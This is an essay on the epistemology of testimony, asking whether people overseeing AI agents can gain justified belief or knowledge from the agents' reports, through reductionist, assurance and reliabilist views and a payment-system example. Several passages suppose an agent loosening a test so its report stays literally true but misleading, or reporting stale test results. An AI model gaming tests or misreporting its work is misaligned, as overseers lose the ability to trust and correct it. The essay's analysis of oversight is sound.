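# Can overseers gain knowledge from the reports of AI systems?

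## What overseers rely on, and what it is to learn from testimony

People who supervise AI systems often learn about the systems' work from the systems themselves. An AI agent (a model that carries out a long task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor) finishes its work and writes a statement about it, and a person relies largely on that statement to decide whether to accept the work. Philosophers have theories about when someone may believe a thing because somebody else said it. They developed these theories for human speakers, who can answer for what they say, and how far the theories apply to machines is disputed.

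Take an agent that has worked for twelve hours on a company's payment system. It reports: "All tests pass and I changed nothing outside the billing module." The overseer, meaning the person responsible for checking, correcting or approving what the system does, has to decide this afternoon whether the change goes live. She could understand any page of it. She cannot read all the pages by then, and for most of what she would like to know she has the report and little else. ("Report" here covers any statement an AI system makes to an overseer, and leaves open whether the system thereby tells her anything in the way a colleague would.)

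Her position becomes more common as agents complete longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, defines a time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in the hours a human expert would need, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. An agent is therefore expected to fail half the time at its 50% horizon, and an overseer who cannot inspect the work needs another way to tell the failures from the successes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research and development, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

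Human reading has not kept up with the code AI writes. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." To measure review, they counted the comments that human reviewers left on code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on changes without it. Reviewers seem to be commenting less on all code, though a lot of AI use leaves no trace and the typical regular contributor was by then submitting nearly three times as much code. Comments are only a proxy for attention, and review of the companies'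 private code may differ. But about 80% of the changes without detected AI use still got a formal human review, much as before, so people seem to be approving changes as they used to but reading them less closely.

### What the overseer could check

The agent's one sentence contains two reports of different kinds, and a careful overseer will probably ask for another.

"All tests pass" describes the state of the code, so it is a report about the world. She can rerun the tests in a few minutes, and then she no longer depends on the agent for that fact. But she wanted to know whether the code will charge customers the right amount, and passing tests support that only as far as the tests are good. If the agent had loosened a test inside the billing module, both halves of its sentence would still be true.

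"I changed nothing outside the billing module" is a report about the system's conduct. Version control, the software that records every edit to a body of code, quickly shows which files were altered. But it does not record everything an agent with access to live systems could have done in twelve hours, such as switching a database setting or sending data to an outside service. To confirm that the agent did nothing of that sort, the overseer needs a complete log of its actions and the time to search it.

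Now suppose she asks why the agent rewrote the routine that rounds refunds, and it answers that the old routine lost a cent on split payments. This is a report about its reasoning. She can check whether the old routine lost a cent, but that would not show that the agent rewrote it for that reason. Even if she can read the agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, the model wrote that too, so she would be comparing one of its statements with another. A more independent check would be to fix the fault, restart the agent from the same point, and see whether it still rewrites the routine. That would still only show her how such runs tend to go, which is weaker than learning what happened in this one.

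Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, a name that covers two difficulties. Bodkin and colleagues take one definition from Amodei and others (2016), in which human attention is scarce and the problem is to use it well in training AI models. They take another from Bowman and others (2022), in which the system may be better than its supervisors at most of the relevant skills, so more attention would not be enough. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes up the second difficulty and asks how a weaker evaluator can reliably supervise a more capable system. The overseer of the payment system faces the first, and Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm people long before the work exceeds expert understanding. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise work they could not judge unaided. Some split a hard task into parts that a person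 can check and then combine the verdicts, although *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds it unclear whether this works for research tasks with no precise standard of success. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge, so the person assesses the arguments instead of the task itself (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

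### Justified belief, knowledge and defeaters

If the overseer believes the report, her belief is justified when she holds it on a good enough basis, though a justified belief may still be false. A belief must be true to count as knowledge, and nearly all philosophers think truth alone is not enough, because a lucky guess can be true. Most also think that even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Suppose the agent reports that the tests pass, but its results come from a run it made before its last few edits. It has reported test results accurately a hundred times, so the overseer has decent grounds for believing it. The edits happened to break nothing, and the tests do pass. Her belief is true and, on most accounts, justified, but few philosophers would say she knows that the tests pass. Philosophers have long disputed what must be added to justified true belief to rule out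 this sort of luck.

A defeater is a reason that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. If the overseer learns that the agent has previously reported success on tests it had skipped, she has one. If she then learns that a different agent skipped them, she has a defeater for the defeater, and her original justification comes back.

A defeater can remove someone's justification for a belief even if the defeater is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* recounts a case by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which a normally dependable eye doctor wrongly tells a patient that her drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. The patient ignores this, walks out and sees a badger in the car park. The badger is real and her eyes are fine, but according to Lackey she is not justified in believing it is there, because she has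 a good reason to distrust her eyes and no reason to discount the doctor's warning. A monitoring program that raises a false alarm about the payment agent would put the overseer in the same position. Even if the agent's report is accurate, she should not believe it until she has good reason to discount the alarm.

### The stranger and the hotel

Testimony, in the ordinary sense, is telling someone that something is so. For example, a traveller in a country she has never visited asks a stranger the way to her hotel, and the stranger tells her it is three blocks down the road. Is she justified in believing this?

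Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker's testimony reliable before believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and that the hearer must have no unanswered defeaters. The view goes back at least to David Hume. It is called reductionism because it reduces learning from others to perception, memory and inference. One hears the words, remembers how such statements have turned out before, and infers that this one is probably true.

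Global reductionists ask for reasons to trust testimony in general, while local reductionists ask for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. The local view is stronger because, as Elizabeth Fricker objected to the global version, people are far more dependable on some subjects (their own taste in music, say) than on others (politics), so an overall rate of truth-telling is not much use. Similarly, an agent's good record of reporting test results is a poor guide to how accurately it reports its own reasons.

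The main objection to reductionism is that it leaves people with too little knowledge. The traveller knows almost nothing about the stranger, or about how honestly people in this city answer such questions, yet she seems entitled to walk three blocks down the road. Small children have even less to go on, since they have had no time to check their parents' record. Tim Kenyon has replied in defence of reductionism that the setting of a conversation provides a lot of information even when the speaker is unknown. That seems right for the traveller, who can draw on a lifetime of asking people for things. It helps an overseer less when the agent runs on a model released last month.

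The requirement that her reasons not rest on testimony is also harder to meet than it looks. A hundred earlier reports that she checked herself would meet it, but the developer's published accuracy figures are more testimony. If a second AI system reads the change and approves it, she has another report and needs grounds for believing that one too. Tony Coady used this kind of regress to argue against global reductionism, with an example in which Bill confirms Alice's word and Carly confirms Bill's. The problem now arises in practice. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", as saying that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra" (Astra is the company's model) to read what the first one produced.

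Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is a reason for doubt. The traveller has no such reason, so she may believe the stranger, just as a child may believe a parent. The usual objection is that this permits gullibility. Fricker gives the example of an anonymous writer on an arbitrary website. In Lackey's example, someone walking home sees a group of aliens drop a notebook. It is written in what appears to be English and describes how hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason either to doubt the notebook or to believe it, and believing it outright seems irrational.

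The AI case is uncomfortably close to that of the notebook. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century philosopher to whom non-reductionists trace their view, based the right to believe others on human nature, which he thought disposes people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. A language model gets its dispositions from training, so a non-reductionist needs some other ground for extending the presumption to its reports. The lack of a reason for doubt also counts for little when nobody has looked for one. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, who defend a version of the view, require the hearer to be on the lookout for defeaters. An overseer who has read a twentieth of the change and noticed nothing wrong barely meets that requirement.

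Lackey's own view is one compromise. It requires the hearer to have some positive reasons, though only enough to make reliance not irrational, and the speaker to be reliable in fact. Whether an overseer gains knowledge from an agent's report therefore depends partly on the reasons she can find and partly on the agent's actual reliability, even if she can't verify it.

### Three questions to keep apart

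Discussions of AI reports tend to run together whether the AI testifies, whether the overseer's belief is justified, and whether that belief is knowledge.

Whether an AI testifies depends a good deal on how testimony is defined. Coady's definition requires, among other things, that the speaker offer the statement as evidence and have the competence to make it truly. Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, which requires an intention to convey information, from hearer testimony, which requires an act of communication that the hearer reasonably treats as conveying information. An agent's report might be hearer testimony without being speaker testimony, but even that assumes that producing the text was an act of communication. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) concludes that a language model inherits the products of people's testimony but lacks the standing of a testifier, because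 it does not assume responsibility for anything.

Even if AI systems do not testify, an overseer could still have justified beliefs, or knowledge, based on their reports. Drivers know from a fuel gauge that the tank is nearly empty, though the gauge does not testify. Showing that AI systems do testify would not establish that overseers can learn from them either, since someone notoriously unreliable can testify that humans spontaneously combust all the time without giving anybody a reason to believe it.

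Even if an AI agent knows nothing, its overseer may still gain knowledge from its reports. One argument against this relies on a popular principle, that a hearer can know something from testimony only if the speaker knows it. But the principle is contested even for human speakers. Lackey imagines a creationist teacher who does not believe in human evolution but teaches it accurately from textbooks, and the pupils seem to come to know what their teacher does not. The principle also covers only what people learn by testimony, so if the agent's report is not testimony, the principle does not apply to it, just as it does not apply to a gauge.

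An overseer can also be justified in believing something without knowing it, as the example of the out-of-date test results showed. The overseer can do everything anyone could reasonably ask and still be right by luck.

Four views describe what her belief would need. On the assurance view, a hearer's justification comes at least partly from the speaker's taking responsibility for the truth of what is said. On the reliabilist view, a belief is justified when the process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs, whether or not anyone takes responsibility for the report. The modal safety view (no relation to "AI safety") holds that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. On the remaining view, which is reductionist in spirit, the overseer must weigh the report as evidence along with whatever else she has. Modal safety is a condition on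 knowledge, while the others mainly concern justification, so an overseer could consistently hold that a report justifies her belief and that she still does not know.

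## The assurance view, on which a speaker must stand behind the words

The assurance view starts from a similarity between telling and promising. If a colleague promises to finish a job by Friday, others have a right to plan on it and to complain if it isn't done. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin thought that anyone who says "I know" gives others a similar right to rely on the claim. Angus Ross built an account of testimony on this idea in 1986. Richard Moran gave the view its best-known form in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) and developed it in a book, *The Exchange of Words* (2018).

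Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony* reduces the view to two claims. The first is that people who tell others things often take responsibility for the truth of what they say. The second is that by doing so they can give a hearer a distinctive reason for belief, sometimes one good enough for knowledge. Few would deny the first claim, but it is disputed whether taking responsibility gives a hearer a reason to *believe* anything. If it does, an engineer who tells the overseer "I changed nothing outside the billing module" gives her a reason to believe it that an AI agent producing the same sentence may be unable to give.

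### The photograph and the witness

*La parole donnée* (Boyer 2019) introduces Moran's book with Antonioni's film *Blow-Up*, in which a fashion photographer enlarges a picture he took in a park and finds that he has unintentionally photographed a murder. The print could stand on its own in court as evidence of the killing, whatever he intended when he took it. A witness might also tell the court that she saw the murder. If she had said the same sentence in her sleep or as a pronunciation exercise, she would have told nobody anything. For Moran, her words give the court a reason to believe them as testimony only because she freely and openly presents them as something to believe.

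Moran then argues that if words were ordinary evidence, this openness should undermine their value as evidence. Peter Graham highlights Moran's example in his review of *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A detective who finds a cigarette butt in an ashtray learns something about who has been in the room, but he will discount it if he discovers that somebody put it there to make him believe just that. Every speaker who tells people things is also deliberately trying to bring them to a belief, yet hearers know this and mostly don't mind. Moran concludes that hearers don't treat the words as a clue. They take the speaker to be accepting responsibility for the truth of what she says, and this gives them their reason to believe it.

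Graham is not persuaded, and he seems right. The planted cigarette butt loses its value as evidence because we imagine someone planting it to frame an innocent man. But someone could also leave evidence to help us. Walkers follow the painted arrows on a mountain path because someone put them there to guide them. So a hearer can know that a speaker spoke deliberately and still use her words as evidence, provided he has some idea of her purpose.

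Moran has another argument, which doesn't depend on planted evidence. If a speaker's words matter only as a sign of what she believes, a reliable brain scan would serve the hearer better, since it would remove the chance of a lie. Faulkner (2021), reviewing Moran's *The exchange of words*, compares telling with apologising to explain what the scan would miss. A scan might show that a man is sorry, but the person he hurt may still want him to say so, because in apologising he takes responsibility for what he did. Similarly, a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth. A hearer who treats her words only as a symptom of her beliefs may find out what she thinks, but he overlooks the responsibility she is offering to take.

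This is why Moran separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. In Graham's example, a man says in a strong Scottish accent that he is Scottish. A listener who is convinced by the accent believes the statement without believing the man.

### What the hearer gains

A hearer who accepts an assurance gains a right to complain to the speaker if it turns out false, and a right to pass challenges back to the speaker. In Nickel's example, Frost tells a friend that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library, and the friend believes him. If a third person asks the friend to show that this is true, he needn't search the shelves. He can answer that Frost told him, and Frost must then produce the grounds. Benjamin McMyler bases much of his version of the assurance view on this right to pass challenges back. He argues that if the hearer had merely weighed Frost's words as evidence, he would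 have drawn his own conclusion and would have to defend it himself. Someone asked how they know the temperature can also point to a thermometer, but it has no grounds to produce, and nobody would criticise it for lacking them.

The speaker also has something at stake, as Hinchman (2005) points out in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*. Suppose a woman tells a man that it is noon and he behaves as though she had given him no reason to think so. She may well feel slighted, but she would have no such complaint if he had merely overheard her telling someone else. Hinchman explains the difference by treating telling as an invitation to trust. On his definition, to tell someone a thing sincerely, a speaker must assert it intending to make a right to believe it available to the hearer, and the right must become available simply through the hearer's recognising that intention. Contrary reasons could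 still defeat this right. Understanding the speaker gives the hearer access to the right, but he acquires it only if he also trusts her.

Speakers can withhold the invitation. Hinchman imagines Stephen, who thinks that his companion Anna has been cruel to her mother and knows that telling her so will start an argument. Instead, he muses aloud, as if to himself, that some of her remarks did seem a bit cruel. Anna now has evidence of what he thinks, but she has no right to make him justify it, because he never told her.

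Hinchman does not require the hearer to have evidence that the speaker is trustworthy. A person can believe that he ate cereal for breakfast without first checking that his memory is reliable about such things, so long as it is, and Hinchman thinks that trust in a speaker works the same way. Trust gives a hearer no right to believe the speaker if she is untrustworthy on the subject, or if there is evidence against her that he ought to have. A hearer who has good evidence of her reliability doesn't need her invitation to trust her. He can ignore the fact that she is addressing him and treat her, in Hinchman's phrase, as a "truth-gauge".

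### How could responsibility bear on truth?

The right to complain about a false report is useful, but it does not make a report true. Assurance theorists therefore have to explain how a speaker's taking responsibility could support a belief, rather than only make it polite or socially acceptable to hold. They have given several explanations, which are hard to reconcile.

One explanation is that responsibility makes speakers careful. A speaker who knows that others can hold her to account will try to say only what she can back up, and a hearer who understands this has an extra reason to believe her. Graham thinks Moran must have something like this in mind, since otherwise it is hard to see why a hearer should assume that the speaker has good grounds. This is sensible, but it turns assurance into a sign that the speaker is probably right, which most people would call evidence.

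Ross went further and thought that a hearer who accepts an assurance cannot be charged with carelessness about what he believes, and that his entitlement can be enough for knowledge. *Retraction and Testimonial Justification*, a critical paper, reads both Ross and Moran as holding that, given suitable background conditions, a belief's justification by testimony simply consists in some speaker's responsibility for its truth. That would make the assurance view a real rival to evidential accounts. But a hearer can be blameless and still be badly placed to know the truth. Nickel gives the case of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean whose research was found in 2011 to rest largely on fraudulent data. His colleagues and doctoral students had believed him without running checks that would have exposed the discrepancies. Stapel was highly trained, journals had vetted his work, and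 he had a reputation to lose. His assurances had about the best credentials a hearer could ask for, but they did not protect those who accepted them from error.

Moran's own reply, as Faulkner reports it, is more modest. The reasons that support a belief exist independently of any conversation. A speaker makes her reasons available to others by telling them what she knows, and responsibility is part of that act. Moran adds that a hearer has to understand the act before he can ask whether the speaker is honest or competent. If the crackling of a fire sounded like "the rain has stopped", nobody would wonder whether the fire was sincere. This is a persuasive account of what telling is, but it does not explain how a hearer can be sure that the speaker has any reasons for what she says. Graham notes that Moran says little about when being told something yields knowledge.

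Faulkner thinks the assurance view also needs an account of trust. Liars also present themselves as taking responsibility, so a hearer needs some reason to take a speaker at face value. If his reason is a belief that she is trustworthy, he must then justify that belief, and the argument depends on evidence again. Faulkner appeals instead to an attitude of trust, which Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, contrast with reliance on a thermometer. Someone who relies on a thermometer merely predicts that it will read correctly, whereas someone who trusts a person in Faulkner's sense expects her to be moved by the fact that he depends on her. Social norms support this expectation, because speakers who betray it damage their reputations. Álvarez and Espinosa argue that generative AI stands outside those norms, so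 people can rely on it but cannot trust it. They observe that a driver whose speedometer fails has lost a working instrument but has no cause to feel let down by it, whereas a health professional who misses a common disease deserves reproach.

### Brandom's parrot and the testimony gap

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025), the fullest application of these ideas to machines, takes its main premise from a different philosopher, Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something is an act for which the speaker must answer. Someone who asserts that an object is made wholly of copper is committed to the claims that it conducts electricity and isn't aluminium, and she owes reasons to others who dispute what she says. The commitments extend to behaviour. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks confidently into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite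 toy and run. The child's failure to act shows that he or she hasn't really grasped what the words mean.

Sparrow and Flenady's other premise is that machines cannot be responsible for what they do. They treat this as close to a consensus among people who write about the ethics of AI, but give their own argument for it. To hold something responsible, they argue, we must be able to make sense of its feeling remorse or suffering punishment, and we tell real remorse from irritation by someone's face, voice and bearing. It is hard to see what it would mean to say that something that looked like a filing cabinet was sorry. They admit that this argument is controversial, but say their larger argument needs only the conclusion that machines are not responsible, however one reaches it.

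If asserting something means answering for it, and machines cannot answer for anything, then machines do not assert or testify. Sparrow and Flenady further conclude that a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for it, taking responsibility for its accuracy. They call this the testimony gap, after the "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine does harm and no person seems to be to blame.

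That further conclusion is too strong, as one of Brandom's own examples shows. A trainer has taught a parrot to squawk "Rawk! That is red!" at red things, and it does so reliably. Brandom denies that the parrot has judged anything to be red, since it cannot go on to conclude that the thing has a colour or that it isn't green. But he allows that a person who hears the squawk may infer that something red is in front of the bird, just as an engineer may infer the presence of light from the response of a photocell. So the squawk is evidence even though it isn't testimony. Sparrow and Flenady likewise accept that someone may watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track some fact, and form beliefs accordingly. They add that the person is responsible for doing so.

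On this reading, the output is worthless only until somebody has found out how well it matches the facts and is prepared to answer for relying on it. A reductionist could accept nearly all of that. Sparrow and Flenady add a point about who must answer when the output is wrong, which is useful because people easily lose sight of it. They suggest this happens because somebody has almost always vouched for the machine already, so we rely on the people behind it while thinking we are relying on the machine.

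Sparrow and Flenady's account of vouching is fairly permissive. A voucher needs the right position and qualifications, usually including some way of assessing whether the machine is working properly. Membership of a profession or a record of sound judgement may help to establish this. She need not always be able to explain how the machine works, because it may be enough that someone with such a record has seen it work reliably over time. The wider community then decides whether she was entitled to vouch, and it can change its mind, much as judges revise earlier rulings in common law. This is why they say that people can plaster over the gap but never close it.

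Sparrow and Flenady remark that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop when a light turns red, and they take this as evidence that it lacks the concept of red. This part of their argument is now dated, because driverless cars do stop at red lights, and an agent that reports a failing test will often go on to repair the code. Brandom's demand that behaviour should match words therefore separates people from machines less clearly than it did. Sparrow and Flenady also argue that nobody can hold the system responsible if it fails to stop, and that point still stands. Whether it is enough to show that AI systems cannot assert anything is disputed.

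### The eavesdropper

Jennifer Lackey has pressed the best-known objection to the assurance view. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a man's friend tells him that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears without either of them noticing her. The friend has assured the man but not Evelyn. Yet the two hearers are equally good at judging what people say, know the same things about the friend, and have no reason for doubt. If the man is justified in believing that the shop is open, it is very hard to see why Evelyn isn't, or why her belief should be any worse than his.

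This leaves the assurance theorist with a dilemma. If the assurance has no bearing on how likely the words are to be true, it belongs to the relationship between speaker and hearer, as the theory requires, but it doesn't seem to support the hearer's belief. If it matters because people who give assurances are more often right, it supports the hearer's belief as evidence, but it supports Evelyn's in the same way.

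Hinchman and McMyler reply that Evelyn and the man come to believe the same thing in different ways. He takes his friend's word, while she has to reason that the friend is trustworthy and evidently thinks the shop is open, so it probably is. *Retraction and Testimonial Justification* grants that an assurance theorist could set eavesdroppers aside and still have plenty to say about ordinary telling. But Hinchman and McMyler's reply shows only that there are two routes to the belief, and Lackey asked whether the man's route leaves him any better off. On Hinchman's account, he should be better off when neither hearer knows anything about the speaker, because trust, unlike inference, needs no evidence. We can test this with the previous section's traveller. Suppose a second tourist, standing within earshot, also hears the stranger say that the hotel is three blocks down the road. It seems unlikely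 that he must stay in doubt while the first sets off.

A more promising reply, which Hinchman developed in later work, is that speakers fit their assurances to what the hearer needs. Nickel illustrates it with Henrik, who is wondering whether some leftovers are safe to eat, and Serena, who believes they are. If Henrik could read this belief off her brain waves, he still might not be able to rely on it, because he may recently have had food poisoning and want a stricter standard than hers. But if Serena knows this and assures him anyway, she has taken his standard into account. Henrik then gains something that reading her brain waves wouldn't give him. But an eavesdropper who shared his worries and heard the exchange would gain it too. The benefit comes from the speaker applying the right standard, and being the person addressed matters because it usually leads the speaker to do so.

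According to Graham, Moran thinks that the eavesdropper and the person addressed get the same reason for belief, although only the person addressed gets the right to complain. Critics usually attack a different position. Graham compares Moran's view to a speed limit, which only the police can enforce, but which lets every driver expect other drivers to keep roughly to it because the police are there. This answers the objection from Evelyn's case, but it makes the reason look like evidence about how people behave when somebody can hold them to account, which is the other side of Lackey's dilemma. Moran would reject the label "evidence", since he applies it only to things that count regardless of anyone's intentions. But reductionists never used the word that narrowly, and much of the disagreement may be verbal.

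The rights also divide hearers less cleanly than McMyler supposes. Some philosophers think that an eavesdropper may demand a justification too. Some evidence suggests that most people disagree, but Nickel (2013) offers an explanation unrelated to the grounds for belief, which is that Evelyn should not demand that the friend defend his remark because the conversation was private.

On balance, Lackey's objection succeeds against the claim that being offered an assurance, by itself, makes a hearer's belief better founded than an eavesdropper's. Assurance may still be useful, because being accountable to others may well make speakers more accurate, which helps anyone listening as well as the people they address. The objection also doesn't settle the case of AI. Evelyn, the eavesdropper, hears words that somebody has stood behind, even if not for her benefit. If no one stands behind an AI agent's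 report, the overseer doesn't have even an overheard assurance.

*Retraction and Testimonial Justification* gives a case closer to hers, in which the speaker is no longer committed to anyone. A speaker who says "I take it back" cancels her responsibility for what she said, without having to call it false or explain herself. Suppose a witness describes a theft to a shopkeeper in convincing detail, then sees the thief's brother come in and says "never mind, forget it". She no longer stands behind the story, but the shopkeeper would be foolish to stop believing it. An assurance theorist can answer that the shopkeeper is now relying on evidence instead of on her word. Perhaps he is, but his belief seems no worse as a result.

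### What this leaves the overseer

Suppose a human engineer had sent the overseer the report on the payment system: "All tests pass and I changed nothing outside the billing module." The engineer would know that the overseer has to decide this afternoon. An honest engineer who had loosened a test would mention it, because the report would otherwise mislead her even though it was literally true. If her manager later asked how she knew that the rest of the system was untouched, she could send him to the engineer. If the report turned out to be false, she could be angry with the engineer.

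An assurance theorist who thinks that machines cannot take responsibility must deny her all of this when the report comes from an agent. She can type a complaint, and the agent will probably produce an apology, but an apology is not worth much if nobody takes responsibility by making it. She can also challenge the report, and the agent will offer grounds. Hinchman treats a speaker's readiness to give good reasons as a sign of reliability, but it is a weaker sign when a system can write fluent reasons for almost anything, so she would have to check the reasons themselves.

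The most practical loss is that an overseer has no right to believe the reports of a model released last month until she or somebody else has compared its reports with the facts. By Hinchman's standard, she may take a new colleague at his word on his first day, before she has any evidence about him, so long as he is in fact trustworthy and nothing she ought to know counts against him.

On the assurance view, the overseer can still rely on evidence. Hinchman allows that a person who merely hears an assertion may believe it if she has good grounds for thinking the speaker reliable, and the overseer can treat an agent as a truth-gauge on the same terms. If she has checked a hundred of its test reports and found them accurate, she has a reason to believe the next one. That reason does not apply to the agent's account of why it rewrote the refund routine.

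The engineer's word would not have been enough on its own either. Nickel concludes from the Stapel affair that where standards are high, as in science, people should make substantial checks of their own and rely much less on assurance. Standards should surely be as high for code that charges customers' cards. The lack of an assurance from the agent therefore matters less to her than it first appears, since she should have rerun the tests and looked at the list of altered files whoever wrote the report.

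A person could also vouch for the agent, perhaps someone at the company that made it or on the team that tested it. The overseer would then have that person's assurance, but only of what the person had vouched for. For example, someone who vouches that the agent's test reports are accurate ninety-nine times in a hundred has not vouched for the accuracy of any particular report.

If nobody else vouches for the report, she does so herself by approving the change, because the people who run the payment system will rely on her approval. If something goes wrong, "the agent said so" will not justify her decision. Sparrow and Flenady, using a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell, say that it could at most excuse her. To justify her decision, she would have to give her grounds for thinking the agent reliable on that particular matter. Sparrow and Flenady also warn that it may be unjust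 to hold people responsible for claims they had no means of checking. If a company asks her to approve twenty times more code than she can read, her name will be on every approval, but she will have had little basis for most of them.

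## The reliabilist view, on which accurate reporting is enough

Reliabilists think the overseer can be justified in believing the agent's report even if nobody vouches for it. The report has to come from a source that is usually right about such things, though she may not have to know this.

Alvin Goldman gave the theory its standard form in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He proposes that we call beliefs formed by wishful thinking or guesswork unjustified because these processes mostly lead to error, and beliefs formed by memory or careful reasoning justified because these mostly lead to the truth. The proposal also explains why some beliefs are better justified than others. Someone who has had a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards is better justified in believing it is there than someone who glimpsed it far off, because distant glimpses mislead people more often. Goldman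 declines to say how reliable a process must be, since the ordinary idea of justification is vague on the point, but it need not be perfectly reliable.

Goldman's theory, process reliabilism, treats a process as anything that takes inputs and produces beliefs. Vision doesn't start from beliefs, so it is reliable if it produces mostly true ones. Even good reasoning can't be expected to reach the truth from false premises, so Goldman requires only that reasoning produce mostly true beliefs when its starting beliefs are true. He calls this conditional reliability. A belief is justified when every step in its history is reliable in whichever sense applies.

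The overseer's belief has a short history of this kind. She sees on her screen that the agent reported that all tests pass, and her eyesight is good. She then moves from "the agent reported it" to "the tests pass". That step is conditionally reliable if the tests usually pass when such an agent reports that they do. It doesn't matter what the agent believes or whether it can answer for its words, and the overseer doesn't have to be able to defend the step. Goldman points out that people often remain justified in believing things long after forgetting the evidence, and he thinks that animals and young children have justified beliefs without any views on where these came from. His view therefore avoids the problem that children pose for reductionists. Evelyn the eavesdropper isn't a problem for it either, since she and the person addressed hear the same reliable speaker.

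### The creationist teacher

Lackey's example of a creationist teacher is meant to refute the common assumption that a speaker's words are worth believing because they express what the speaker believes. The teacher, called Stella in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accurately teaches her fourth-graders that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't know this, because she doesn't believe it, but her students seem to know it.

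Lackey makes the same point with the patient who ignored her eye doctor's mistaken warning and so wasn't justified in believing that there was a badger. She later tells her friend Fred about the badger. He doesn't know about the warning and has good reason to think her reliable, and he seems to come to know that there was a badger there. Lackey concludes that hearers learn from speakers' words, and that those words can be reliable even when the speaker's belief is missing or unjustified. Elizabeth Fricker has argued against her that the speaker must know what she reports, and not just be a reliable source of information. Lackey criticises Fricker's arguments in *Reliability and knowledge in the epistemology of testimony*.

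If Stella's disbelief doesn't stop her pupils from gaining knowledge, an agent's lack of beliefs need not stop an overseer from gaining it. This is a strong argument that the source of a report need not believe it. It gives less support to the claim that nobody has to vouch for the agent, because Stella's school and her pupils' parents can hold her to account for what she teaches. An assurance theorist could accept the Stella case and say that she assures her class of something she privately rejects. To show that vouching is also unnecessary, the reliabilist has to rely on Lackey's eavesdropper case, which suggests that assurance supports belief only by making speakers more accurate.

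### Can a source give knowledge that it lacks?

What Stella tells her pupils also comes originally from people who know about evolution, whereas nobody knew that the tests had passed before the agent reported it. Does this difference affect whether overseers can gain knowledge from the agent's report?

Philosophers discuss this under the heading of counter-closure. Under a closure principle, someone who knows a premise and competently deduces a conclusion from it also knows the conclusion. Under a counter-closure principle, someone who knows a conclusion solely by inferring it from a premise must have known the premise. The version for testimony, which Stella's case counts against, is that a speaker must know whatever a hearer comes to know solely on her word. Baggio argues in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* that all these counter-closure principles are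 false, and that this removes an obstacle to AI systems giving people knowledge and even understanding.

The principle already has trouble with ordinary inference. In an example of Ted Warfield's, a man with a meeting at seven looks at his expensive watch and reasons that it is exactly 2:58, so he isn't late. He plainly knows that he isn't late, although he inferred it from a false belief, since it is actually 2:57. Baggio explains that if the man discovered the error, he could still competently fall back on a nearby truth, that it is about 2:58, and reach the same conclusion. In a different case, someone believes that a classmate owns a Ford because one of them, Nogot, claims to own one. Nogot doesn't, but another classmate happens to. This person has no nearby truth to fall back on, so the belief is true by luck and isn't knowledge. An AI agent can make either kind of mistake. If it reports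 that all 412 tests pass when the suite has only 411, the overseer can still learn that the whole suite passes. But she can't learn this from the report if the agent ran the wrong suite, even if the right one happens to pass.

In discussing testimony, Baggio compares Stella with a climate-change denier who teaches climate science accurately and with a fictional medical AI called HealthBot-X. In the HealthBot-X case, a man has suffered for five years from weakness and pain that no specialist can explain. HealthBot-X reviews his symptoms and scans, suggests a rare disorder called stiff-person syndrome, and recommends an antibody test. His doctors accept the diagnosis and treat him, and he improves. Baggio argues that in all three cases the source draws on good methods and conveys the result accurately, and the hearers learn something that the source neither believes nor knows.

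But the doctors reviewed the suggestion and had the results of an antibody test, so it is doubtful that they knew the diagnosis solely from HealthBot-X's report. Baggio replies that the system prompted the test and gave them a first, basic understanding of the illness, which the test results then built on. That seems right about where the idea came from, but it doesn't show that the doctors knew the diagnosis before the test. A careful doctor would probably have said that they didn't.

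Baggio's better example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The physical principles were known, but nobody could apply them to so many complicated molecules, and AlphaFold produced structures that no biologist already knew. The example also counts against a weaker principle, which allows ignorant go-betweens like Stella but requires a knower at the start of the chain, because AlphaFold's predictions don't have one.

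Baggio answers the objection that AlphaFold doesn't testify at all by arguing that testimony requires a source that can do well or badly by some standard, and that a thing can meet this requirement without understanding the standard. A heart that pumps poorly is a poor heart, though nobody blames it. Likewise, a diagnostic system can be better or worse at giving accurate information, which is its job. This makes "testimony" a rather broad term, since fuel gauges also have a job they can do badly. But the reliabilist doesn't need to call the reports testimony, because the overseer's belief is equally well founded either way.

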